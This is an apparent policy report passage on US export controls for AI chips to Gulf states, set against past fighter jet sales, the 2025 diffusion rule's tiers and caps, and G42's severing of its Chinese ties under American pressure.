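The UAE got its chance to buy F-35s when it agreed in August 2020 to establish relations with Israel. Gould (2020), in *Will Trump sell F-35s to the UAE?*, wrote that the sale was moving at "breakneck speed" while members of Congress asked the Trump administration to justify it. In November the administration proposed a package worth about $23 billion, including 50 F-35s for $10.4 billion, armed drones and munitions. The UAE signed on 20 January 2021, the last day of Trump's first term. The Biden administration reviewed the sale and decided in April to go ahead, but kept negotiating over the conditions.

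One obstacle was Huawei equipment in the country's phone networks. American officials feared that masts near an air base could help China track the jets and study their signals, and they wanted the equipment gone before the first deliveries, which were years away. The other obstacle was Khalifa Port, north of Abu Dhabi city, where the Chinese shipping company COSCO runs a container terminal. In 2021 American intelligence agencies concluded that China was secretly building what they suspected was a military facility there. The UAE stopped the work after American officials objected, but denied that the site was military. American intelligence documents leaked in 2023 indicated that construction had resumed.

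The UAE suspended the F-35 talks in December 2021, citing technical requirements, cost and limits on how it could use the aircraft. That same month it ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. It continued to deal with both China and the United States, sending defence officials to Beijing and Washington within weeks of each other in April 2024 (Gosselin-Malo, 2024, *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting*). The United States has continued to sell it less sensitive weapons. CNA's *US approves $1 billion arms sale to UAE* (2026) describes an October sale of precision rocket guidance systems.

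The talks failed before any jets arrived, so Washington risked no F-35 secrets. If the jets had been delivered, it would have had more control over them than it had over Iran's F-14s, because F-35 operators depend on American software updates, data files that help the jet recognise enemy radars, and a shared pool of spare parts. Cutting these off would gradually make the jets less useful, but it would not stop a Chinese engineer from examining one in a hangar.

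In September 2026 the Trump administration approved a $24 billion sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia. The Pentagon had similar concerns about this sale, warning in assessments that the kingdom's military ties with Beijing and its Chinese telecom equipment could expose the jet's systems, according to ynet Global's *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology* (2026). The Irish Times' *Trump administration approves $24bn sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026) noted that the approval came as the conflict in the Middle East escalated, and that Congress was likely to resist the sale. Washington's willingness to tolerate a buyer's ties to China seems to depend partly on how much it needs the buyer at the time.

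### How often allies keep their commitments

These three cases are famous because something went wrong. Many other countries have flown American fighters for decades without having a revolution or acquiring a Russian radar, so these three cases can't be used to estimate how often allies become a problem. Political scientists have tried to measure how often states honour alliance treaties when a war triggers their obligations, which is a similar question.

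Estimates of how often states honour their alliance commitments in war range from 14%, for defence pacts since 1945, to about three-quarters, for treaties before then. Much of the early work counted only whether a state joined its ally's war. In 2000, Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues found a much higher rate by checking what each treaty promised, since some require only neutrality or consultation, and whether the war met the treaty's conditions. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found a sharp fall after 1945. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) gives the newest estimate, using updated data and comparing several coding rules.

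| Study | Period | Commitments tested | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Alliances confronted with war | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Defence, offence and non-aggression pacts | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | All types in their data | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts only | 14% (6 of 43) |
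| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Alliances invoked by war | About two-thirds |

The low figure for recent decades probably understates how reliable alliances are. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, points out that the method counts only alliances tested by a war between states, so it leaves out those strong enough to prevent an attack. Only 19% of active defence alliances were tested this way after 1945, compared with 53% before.

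Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count an ally as having joined a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. By this standard, the United States honoured none of its commitments between 1945 and 2003. Storm traces that result to only five cases, including two from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, both of which the United States had promised to defend. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but say that a few closely related cases account for the result in those alliances.

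Some American critics of Gulf chip sales worry because the hosts are monarchies. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, argues that democracies are not more reliable allies, and that a state's strategic situation and its opportunities to back out matter more. If so, officials should consider the threats a host faces and its alternatives before its form of government.

These percentages don't measure how likely a host is to keep a promise about chips. That promise should be easier to keep than a promise to fight, because keeping Chinese customers out of a data centre demands far less of a government than going to war. But it is also much easier to break in secret, since a government can ignore a tenant's false company papers for years, while its absence from an ally's war would be obvious.

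### How often arms supplies change a buyer's policy

Research on arms sales is closer to the chip problem because it examines whether a supplier can change a buyer's behavior. *Arms as Influence* (Sislin, 1994) covers 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to use arms to make a recipient comply with U.S. wishes. The Cato Institute reports that Sislin coded 80, or 42%, as successful.

Cato argues that this rate is too high, because in 30 of the successes the United States simply bought something, such as raw materials or access to a military base. Without those cases the rate drops to 50 out of 161, or 31%. That may be somewhat low, because Cato removes the successful purchases without reporting how many failed ones remain in the total. Both rates measure immediate results, so the Shah's Iran could count as a success in 1975 even though it was a disaster by 1979.

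Sislin found that American attempts to influence arms recipients worked better when the United States offered rewards, sought a change in the recipient's foreign policy, and supplied a larger share of its weapons. All three conditions favour a supplier that offers future chips in return for limits on Chinese access, especially as Gulf hosts get nearly all their advanced chips from American designers. Attempts also worked better with civilian governments and in the early Cold War, when American power was greater.

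Giving a government more weapons does not generally seem to make it more cooperative. Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, studied American military aid from 1990 to 2004, measuring cooperation from records of events between governments. They tried to account for some recipients already agreeing with Washington more than others. With few exceptions, more aid was associated with less cooperation. Washington also tended to cut aid after a recipient became more cooperative and raise it after cooperation fell, whereas a supplier using aid as leverage would do the reverse.

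In a later summary, *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, Sullivan calls the best-fitting explanation "reverse leverage", in which the United States gives the most aid to governments whose bases, oil or intelligence it needs, and those governments know it. Military aid is free to the recipient, whereas a Gulf state that pays for its chips and promises huge investments in America may have even more reverse leverage.

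A buyer can also gain leverage by complaining. *Arms for influence?* (Spindel 2023) describes how smaller partners accuse a great power of disloyalty, knowing that it worries about what its other allies will think. In the mid-1960s King Hussein of Jordan said he felt less valued than Israel and suggested he might take Soviet weapons. American officials considered him pro-Western but armed Jordan anyway, partly to show Moscow that it could not win him over. Spindel finds that such complaints work better for partners with a good record, and that they worked for Taiwan but not for Pakistan.

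American officials often fear that attaching conditions will drive a buyer to a rival. Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, argues that this fear stops Washington from using conditional aid, the approach that research finds most effective. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* gives good reasons to doubt that buyers who are refused weapons will align with a rival, partly because changing suppliers is difficult.

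*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation on Iraq and Pakistan, predicts how a buyer will react when a supplier withholds arms, based on whether the buyer has another source and whether it believes the supplier really cares about its security. The buyer may give in, bargain, endure the shortage or find a new supplier. Iran endured the shortage because nobody else made F-14 parts, while the UAE had another source and bought French jets.

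### Where chips differ from fighters

The UAE could reject American conditions on the F-35 without relying on China because it could buy the Rafale, a capable French fighter. A host that wants a very large data centre currently has no comparable Western alternative to American chips, so Washington can ask for stricter terms than it could on the F-35.

Once the chips have arrived, cutting off supplies does less immediate damage to an AI cluster than to an air force. An F-14 needs a steady flow of parts made for no other machine, while an AI server mostly needs ordinary replacements, such as fans, power supplies and cables, which many companies sell. The server could run for years after supplies stopped, but it would lose value much faster than a fighter. The F-14 that destroyed the MiG in 1987 had been in Iran for about a decade and was still dangerous, whereas few companies today would pay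 for the electricity to train a leading AI model on Nvidia chips from 2016. A hostile government that seized a new cluster would therefore gain most in the first few years, when the supplier could do least about it.

Chips, unlike fighters, also have both civilian and military uses, so refusing to sell them affects the buyer's whole economy, including its hospitals and banks. An inspector cannot tell from a server whether it is being used to design medicines or missiles. Even weapons are hard to track after a sale. The Cato Institute found that twelve people in Washington ran the State Department's programme for checking how buyers use American arms, in a system that handled more than 38,000 licence applications in 2016. For chips, officials would have to check not only where they are but also what they are used for, which a customer can change in an afternoon.

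A rival can benefit from a fighter if it captures, studies or borrows one, or if the owner joins its side, but it can benefit from chips by renting them over a network while the host remains an American ally. That requires no revolution like Iran's, no Russian radar like Turkey's and possibly no decision by the host's government. An American operator can at least close a renter's account while it controls the site, whereas Grumman, which built the F-14, could do nothing about the aircraft left in Iran.

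## The 2025 rule that sorted countries into three tiers

The United States has always sold fighters one buyer at a time, but in January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to govern chip sales to the whole world with a single regulation, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The diffusion rule required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any country, then waived or eased that requirement according to how much American officials trusted the destination. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

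### The three tiers

The top tier held the United States and 18 other countries: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. Companies based in these countries could generally buy chips for use there without a licence, but they had to certify that they would not pass the chips on or rent out enough of them for an outsider to train a leading model.

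The bottom tier was Macau and the countries in group D:5, such as China, Russia and Iran, where the existing near-ban remained. The middle tier held all the other countries, about 120 by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

A company's nationality mattered as well as its location. A Polish company with a data centre in Germany could not use the exemption for German companies, although BIS would normally have approved its licence.

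### What the middle tier could buy

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip, this is roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP under ordinary licences from 2025 through 2027:

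790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 50,000 chips would need about 64 megawatts. The GB200 version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip has a TPP of about 40,000. The same cap would allow just under 20,000 of them, in about 275 racks drawing 33 to 38 megawatts before cooling. That power draw is less than 4% of the one-gigawatt first phase in Abu Dhabi.

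Even under the cap, a country could have trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which BIS treated as the edge of the frontier. This would have taken about two months with all 50,000 H100s in one cluster, running at 40% of their rated speed. Every middle-tier country had the same cap, so Malta, with under 600,000 people, could have received as much as India, with 1.4 billion.

The rule allowed several ways around the national cap. A buyer outside the bottom tier could receive a small quantity of chips each year without a licence. A government could double its country's cap by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The largest allowances went to companies that BIS approved in advance, called validated end users. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an approved company from the middle tier got its own allowance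 in each host country, and its chips did not count against the national cap.

| Allowance | Million TPP | H100 chips | GB200 chips | Megawatts for the GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, per year, no licence | 26.9 | 1,700 | 670 | 1 |
| A country's ordinary licences, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 36 |
| The same, with government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 71 |
| One approved middle-tier company, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 16,000 | 29 |
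| The same company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 71 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 127,000 | 229 |

The power figures assume 130 kilowatts per rack of 72 chips and leave out cooling.

BIS set the company allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected a leading developer to need. An approved Emirati company could therefore keep growing but would stay roughly one generation behind. To qualify, it had to meet the security standard that the US government applies to its most sensitive unclassified cloud data and to disclose its dealings with the governments and armed forces of bottom-tier countries.

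### How much an American company could place abroad

Approved companies from the top tier, including the big American cloud providers, faced percentage limits instead. They could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. Approved American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

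Suppose an American company owned the equivalent of one million H100s. It could put 70,000 each in India, the UAE and Brazil, but only 40,000 in a fourth middle-tier country. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. The 7% limit reduced the danger that a host would seize a site or threaten to close it, because no middle-tier government could have held more than a small part of one company's compute.

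It would also have prevented a single company from building on the scale the Gulf wanted. At Soliman's figure of 500,000 Blackwells per gigawatt, a company would have needed more than seven million Blackwells worldwide to be allowed to fill a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. That is more than all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

### The control on model weights

The rule also contained the first American export controls on model weights, as the law firm Steptoe noted. They covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations whose developers keep the weights private. By default, BIS would refuse a licence to give such weights to a company from outside the top tier. A top-tier company could store them anywhere except in the bottom tier if it met security requirements. An American developer could thus run its best model from its own data centre in Abu Dhabi, but an Emirati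 company could not hold a copy without a licence.

BIS chose this strict policy because a single theft could give an adversary a model permanently. The policy added no new limits on using a model over a network, so a hospital in Kenya could still have used the best American models. It exempted published weights, and also private models weaker than the best published one, since there is little reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. The control also covered models trained abroad on American chips, which gave Washington a claim over a host country's own best models.

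### How countries got into the top tier

BIS gave two criteria. The government needed to have taken measures against diversion, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security interests of the United States and its allies. The rule lists the countries without explaining why each was chosen, so outsiders can only compare the list with the criteria.

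Alliance membership does not explain which countries were in the top tier. The tier included only 13 of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States, but it also included Ireland, which is not in NATO. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in it. Spain was included but Portugal was not, although both apply the same EU regulation on exports of sensitive goods and trade with each other without customs checks. Some national authorities may enforce that regulation better than others, but BIS published no comparison.

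A country's usefulness to American policy may explain more of the sorting. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and the United States needs their help to enforce its controls on China. This does not explain the placement of New Zealand or Norway.

Israel flies the F-35 and has a large chip design industry, so it should have done well on the ecosystem criterion. Its record on China is less reassuring, because it cancelled the sale of an airborne radar system to Beijing in 2000 only under American pressure. Singapore has strict trade laws, but many companies buy goods there for use elsewhere. Nvidia reported that customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025, while products shipped there accounted for less than 2%.

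### India: a partner against China that buys from Russia

India is hard to grade because its ties to China and Russia are so different. It works with the United States, Japan and Australia in a group called the Quad, and its soldiers fought Chinese troops on their shared border in 2020. But Russia supplied 36% of India's arms imports from 2020 to 2024, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, and India became one of the largest buyers of Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine. India also began receiving Russia's S-400 air defense system in 2021. The United States had sanctioned Turkey for buying the same system but never sanctioned India, though in August 2025 it imposed an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil.

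India therefore has its own reasons to keep a promise to exclude Chinese customers from its data centres, but much less reason to keep a similar promise about Russia. Bloomberg, citing trade records, reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped about 1,100 Dell servers built for AI work to Russia that year. A country can be a good risk with respect to one rival and a doubtful one with respect to another, and a single tier cannot reflect that difference.

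Before the diffusion rule, Indian companies could buy advanced chips without a licence, because BIS had put India in Country Group A:5 in 2018 and the 2023 licence requirement did not extend to it. The rule would have put India under the same cap as the rest of the middle tier. The cap fit poorly with the rest of American export law, since the section of the regulations that contained it, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, also has a general policy of approving licences for India, even for some military equipment. Officials in New Delhi had reason to take the cap seriously at first. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence research institute, observed that the framework seemed to be surviving as the new Trump administration discarded earlier policies.

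Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, India could in practice buy chips without a licence again, although the cap remained in law until November 2026. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam, India, planned at gigawatt scale. When BIS withdrew the cap, it restored the older licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added five countries, including Singapore but not India. A Singaporean company therefore now needs a licence for chips that an Indian company can generally buy without one. Indian data centres are still subject to the new remote access rule, which covers large Chinese and Russian customers because both countries are in D:5.

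### The objections and the case for the rule

Governments in the middle tier disliked being ranked below their neighbours. The day the rule came out, the European Commission expressed concern about the limits on some EU members and argued that selling them chips was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. BIS had reasoned in the rule that chips could be stolen or diverted even in an ally with strong export controls. That is a fair reason to monitor every large shipment, but it does not explain why the rule capped Portugal but not Spain.

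Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in February 2025 that countries in the middle tier would turn to China. Huawei produced so few chips that this was a realistic danger only for small orders. Many of those orders would have been exempt from the caps, because the diffusion rule let each buyer have the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

American companies also objected to the cost, because they would have needed licences for many more countries, with a firm purchase order behind each application, and could have lost sales once a country reached its cap. BIS had already argued that publishing the caps for three years would let companies plan, and that approved companies could avoid applying for each shipment. The limits on building abroad would probably have affected few companies at first, since estimates by Richardson and colleagues suggest that American companies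 kept less than a third of their compute abroad. The limits would have mattered more as the Gulf campuses grew.

### Unenforced, but still law

On 13 May 2025, the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia, the Commerce Department announced that it had begun to rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. They covered chips used to train AI models, ways to prevent diversion, and the legal risks of dealing in China's own advanced chips.

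The rule stayed in the regulations. In June 2026, eCFR still showed the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps and the control on model weights. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, still showed the 25%, 7% and 50% limits in late August. In January 2026, BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China by amending the licensing policy that contained the caps it was ignoring.

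In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. The GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that it was, because it suspended legal duties for everyone. BIS should therefore have sent it to Congress before it took effect, but had not. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule remained legally in force. It added that the government has five years to bring an export case, so companies could not be sure that a later administration would overlook shipments this one had allowed.

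Selective enforcement also left companies unsure which older restrictions still applied. BIS issued guidance on Chinese-owned companies in May 2026, after what Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described as a possible 18-month gap in enforcement. BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept an exemption for chip and server manufacturers and continued to apply American law worldwide to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

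### From a general rule to separate deals

While companies waited for a replacement, Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possibilities, including a stricter worldwide system without tiers, controls aimed at Southeast Asia, and direct negotiations with individual governments. The Trump administration negotiated with the Gulf states first and put off new controls on Southeast Asia until November 2026. It had leverage over the UAE and Saudi Arabia because BIS still required licences for countries in group D:4, which included both. It lacked that leverage over Poland and India, whose companies could buy chips without a licence.

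The November 2025 licences allowed G42 and Humain 35,000 Blackwells each, which amounts to between 1.4 billion and 2.1 billion TPP, depending on the version. That is roughly two to three times the diffusion rule's cap for an entire country through 2027. But the rule would also have let an approved middle-tier company own 1.58 billion TPP in one country by the end of 2025. The two Gulf companies therefore got about as much as the Biden system might have given them, or somewhat more, and they got it through negotiation instead of a published test.

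Separate deals let officials hold back a large host's next batch of chips, but they also let officials accept investment in place of security. That would have been harder under a rule that listed the security requirements in advance. Each concession also affects the next negotiation. Since BIS moved the UAE to Country Group A:5 in July 2026, Saudi officials have had a precedent to cite when they ask for the same status.

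## G42's ties to China and the bargain of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, before the diffusion rule, the Biden administration pressed G42, the UAE's leading AI company, to cut its ties to China if it wanted advanced American technology. G42 agreed to remove its Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. American officials still disagree about how complete the break was, and much of the evidence on both sides comes from anonymous sources.

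### The company and the people who run it

G42 was founded in 2018 and had about 25,000 employees in 2024. Its subsidiaries run data centres, cloud services, clinics and satellites, and one of them, Presight, analyses data for governments. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. His private investment firm, Royal Group, is G42's parent company, and he also oversees two of Abu Dhabi's state investment funds, according to Bloomberg (2024). Mubadala, another state fund, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own smaller stakes.

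The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, whereas in most countries the person in that post can examine a company's foreign ties from the outside. His control probably made bargaining easier for Washington, since one man could commit both G42 and a good part of the state. It also meant that few people in Abu Dhabi could check whether he kept his word.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up his American citizenship. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) linked him to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that develop technology with military uses. He had held senior posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati spyware company DarkMatter, and the committee said he was also executive director of its Beijing branch. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* (2026),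 a partisan report, adds that he once ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies believed the Emirati government used to spy on users.

### Huawei, BGI and the China fund

Huawei supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment. American officials say that Huawei has ties to China's military and that its equipment exposes customers to Chinese spying, which Huawei denies. The officials worried more about G42 than about an ordinary Huawei customer because G42 also wanted to install the best American chips.

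G42 worked with BGI, a Chinese genomics group, on Covid tests and on a project to map the genes of the Emirati population. Nevada received the two companies' tests as a donation in 2020, and American officials warned the state not to use them because they feared China would obtain Americans' genetic data. BIS put several BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2023. In its letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that G42's computing power could help BGI analyse the data it had already collected. If so, BGI could have benefited from American chips without buying any.

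G42 set up a $10 billion technology fund, 42XFund, and hired a former executive of the Chinese online retailer JD.com to run its Shanghai office. In 2023 the fund bought a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and invested in a JD.com subsidiary, according to The Wire China. Presight had also agreed to work with the Singapore arm of Tongdun Technology, a Chinese company, to develop AI products for governments.

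The shares were the easiest of these ties to give up and probably the least dangerous. A stake in ByteDance gave G42 a reason to want ByteDance to do well, but it didn't give ByteDance access to G42's machines. Huawei engineers who maintained a server might have had access, and BGI could have become a customer.

### Pressure, promises and Microsoft's money

In October 2023 BIS extended its chip licence requirement to the UAE, so G42 could no longer count on buying advanced Nvidia chips. The company also had a lot of other American business to protect, including agreements with Microsoft, OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras.

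The dispute became public in late November, when the New York Times reported that American officials had pushed G42 to drop Huawei and other Chinese companies. According to Fortune (2023), the Times's sources were anonymous officials, who also described a classified CIA report on Xiao. They said Washington had warned G42 and Emirati intelligence officials that China was using the company to spy on the United States. At a conference in Abu Dhabi that week, Xiao replied that G42 had always kept American data safe.

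By 7 December Xiao had told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he said (Confino, 2023, *‘We cannot work with both sides’*). He also gave a commercial reason, saying that Chinese companies were not leaders in AI. Bloomberg later reported that G42 had secretly agreed with the Biden administration during 2023 to turn away from Beijing, which suggests the change was less sudden than it looked. The agreement followed talks with the Commerce Department, and its terms have never been clear.

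On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. The names of ten of the 13 included a Chinese city. G42 said it "categorically denies" the committee's claims about links to the Chinese government and its arms industry, SpaceWar reported. The department did not list G42.

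In February 42XFund told the Financial Times that it had "divested from all its investments in China" (*Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*). The fund would not discuss individual sales or say how much it had held, but two unnamed people said the sales included its ByteDance shares. Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

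Microsoft announced its investment on 16 April 2024. Its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and Microsoft said it had consulted both governments closely, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). G42 also agreed to run its AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and the two companies promised to support a $1 billion fund for software developers.

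The announcement included an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between two companies that gives assurances to both governments, as the joint statement by G42 and Microsoft shows. The companies promised to follow American and international trade and security rules and to better protect the systems they would run together. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* adds that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

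This arrangement made Microsoft the main inspector. Microsoft knows the technology far better than most government officials, and it would risk its own export licences if it ignored a breach. But it had also invested $1.5 billion in G42 and hoped to win customers through it, so reporting a breach would have cost it money. The US government could still punish G42 by refusing it chips, but only if someone told it about the breach.

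That June, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership "generally a positive development" because Microsoft was an alternative to Huawei, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment in UAE AI* (Lim, 2024). Others in Washington were less sure. Bloomberg reported in July that people at the Pentagon doubted G42 would separate fully from China. That month, the Republican chairmen of two House committees asked for a classified briefing on the deal, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

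### The China fund moves to Lunate

Also in July 2024, Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that another Abu Dhabi investment firm, Lunate, had taken over management of 42XFund and planned to hire a small team to run it. Lunate declined to comment.

Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private firm, Royal Group, owns most of it and is also G42's parent company. The fund had therefore moved from one part of his business holdings to another.

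Bloomberg's sources said the fund still held stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com, five months after the fund said in February that it had sold all its Chinese investments. The fund's statement may have been false or incomplete, or the fund may have counted a transfer among the family's companies as a sale. Bloomberg's sources may also have been wrong about what it still held.

How much this matters depends on what Washington wanted from the sale. Moving the fund to Lunate did a good deal to separate the company that would hold American chips from Chinese business partners, but almost nothing to reduce how much G42's owner has at stake in China. Nobody outside the talks knows what G42 promised, so outsiders cannot say whether the move broke the agreement.

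### The missile report

The most serious allegation concerns events before the bargain. In October 2025, *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed* (Sevastopulo, 2025), published in the Financial Times, described intelligence that American agencies had obtained in 2022. Six people familiar with the intelligence said that G42 had supplied technology to China, which used it to extend the range of its fighter jets' air-to-air missiles. The longer range would give Chinese pilots an advantage over American ones.

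Fewer people, all of them anonymous, gave the details. Two said the technology went to Huawei, two identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17, and two said the technology included software to improve the missiles' flight. The intelligence worried many American officials, but a few were more cautious, and officials disagreed about whether G42 knew what the technology was for. The newspaper could not establish whether G42 knew, and it found no evidence that the transfer would have broken any law.

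G42 rejected the "false and defamatory allegations" and questioned the sources' motives. It denied leaking technology to Huawei, then one of its suppliers, and called the claim "factually baseless". Huawei called it "entirely untrue".

Some critics of the chip deals have drawn more from the report than it supports. The Senate Banking Democrats write that the technology was American, which Sevastopulo does not say. FDD, a Washington institute that favours tough policies towards China, acknowledges in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China Should Throw Sand in the* (2025) that the report is unconfirmed. It still recommends an intelligence review, during which the government should consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

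Even if the intelligence is correct, it does not show that G42 broke its promises, because the company had not yet made them in 2022. It does help explain why the Biden administration asked for them. Sevastopulo reports that the intelligence set off a fierce debate about whether to offer the UAE more cooperation on AI if it stopped working with China. The intelligence also shows a limit of what the administration obtained. G42 can remove Huawei servers, but it cannot take back software it has already given away, and selling shares would not stop an engineer from sending more.

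### The CIA inquiry and Helberg's testimony

The best evidence for a real break comes from a secret CIA inquiry. NoonPost, citing a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in 2023 William Burns, then the agency's director, sent an experienced officer, Jonny Gannon, to the American embassy in Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover. According to NDTV, his task was to find out whether Sheikh Tahnoon could be trusted with America's most advanced AI technology.

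Gannon examined G42's managers, partners and security practices. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* says that his role then shifted to telling Emirati officials what Washington wanted G42 to do before it could receive sensitive technology. G42 replaced Chinese equipment and accepted more security requirements. The inquiry eventually eased American suspicions of the company.

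An officer who spends a long time close to a company's leaders should learn much more than an analyst in Washington, so this counts in G42's favour. But Gannon was helping G42 meet the standard he was supposed to judge it by, and someone in that position may become too willing to decide that the company has met it. The public cannot read the CIA's findings and has only a newspaper's account of the inquiry.

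Chinese state media described the same events as American bullying. Global Times' *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), whose title warns of spies who get in everywhere, says that the CIA intercepted communications and gathered information from G42's employees. In its reading of the American report, the CIA could not confirm anything beyond normal business with China. The article says that G42 had even invited the Americans to examine its staff and databases, and that it received its export licence after it replaced Chinese equipment with products from the American company Cisco. It concludes that "national security" was a pretext for unfair competition, and adds that Washington approved the chips partly because it wanted the UAE's help against Iran.

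American companies gained from the bargain. Huawei lost a customer to Microsoft and Cisco, and Chhabra praised the Microsoft deal for that reason. But a government can have a real security worry and still be glad that its companies profit from the solution. The Global Times article also leaves out the missile intelligence, which, if true, described conduct well beyond normal business.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, gave the most direct official answer about G42's earlier ties to China when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February 2026. He said that "to the best of his knowledge" the company had cut them. MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), which reprints a report by the Gulf business news site AGBI, also quotes him as saying that the government had done "very thorough due diligence" and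 the UAE had taken "verifiable steps".

Helberg's statement is stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing because he testified to Congress under his own name, but it summarizes evidence that he did not publish. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*, reported that he also said the UAE works to address Washington's concerns about "various transactions involving China" when they are raised. That sounds more like a continuing process of complaint and correction than a clean break. Helberg added that Washington has similar worries about most of its partners, including Canada.

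Helberg was also defending a policy of selling chips to a country that had promised $1.4 trillion of investment. Democrats at the hearing asked about a more personal link between the two governments. In January 2025, days before Donald Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. According to the Senate Banking Democrats, Xiao later joined its board. Helberg denied impropriety, saying that the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of misconduct. But independent evidence about G42's Chinese ties is more valuable when the official who clears the company works for a president whose family does business with its chairman.

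The evidence suggests that G42 changed its suppliers and that its owner kept at least some of his Chinese investments for a time. No public evidence shows that G42 gave Chinese users access to restricted American chips after the bargain, but such access would be hard for outsiders to detect. G42's planned monitoring system, which Helberg praised at the hearing, is partly intended to help American officials detect it.

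### What chip access changed

Huawei equipment in the UAE's phone networks had been an obstacle to the F-35 sale, yet two years after those talks stopped, G42 agreed to drop Huawei. It probably agreed in large part because it had no good alternative to American chips. Replacing one company's servers also costs much less and disrupts fewer people than rebuilding a country's phone networks.

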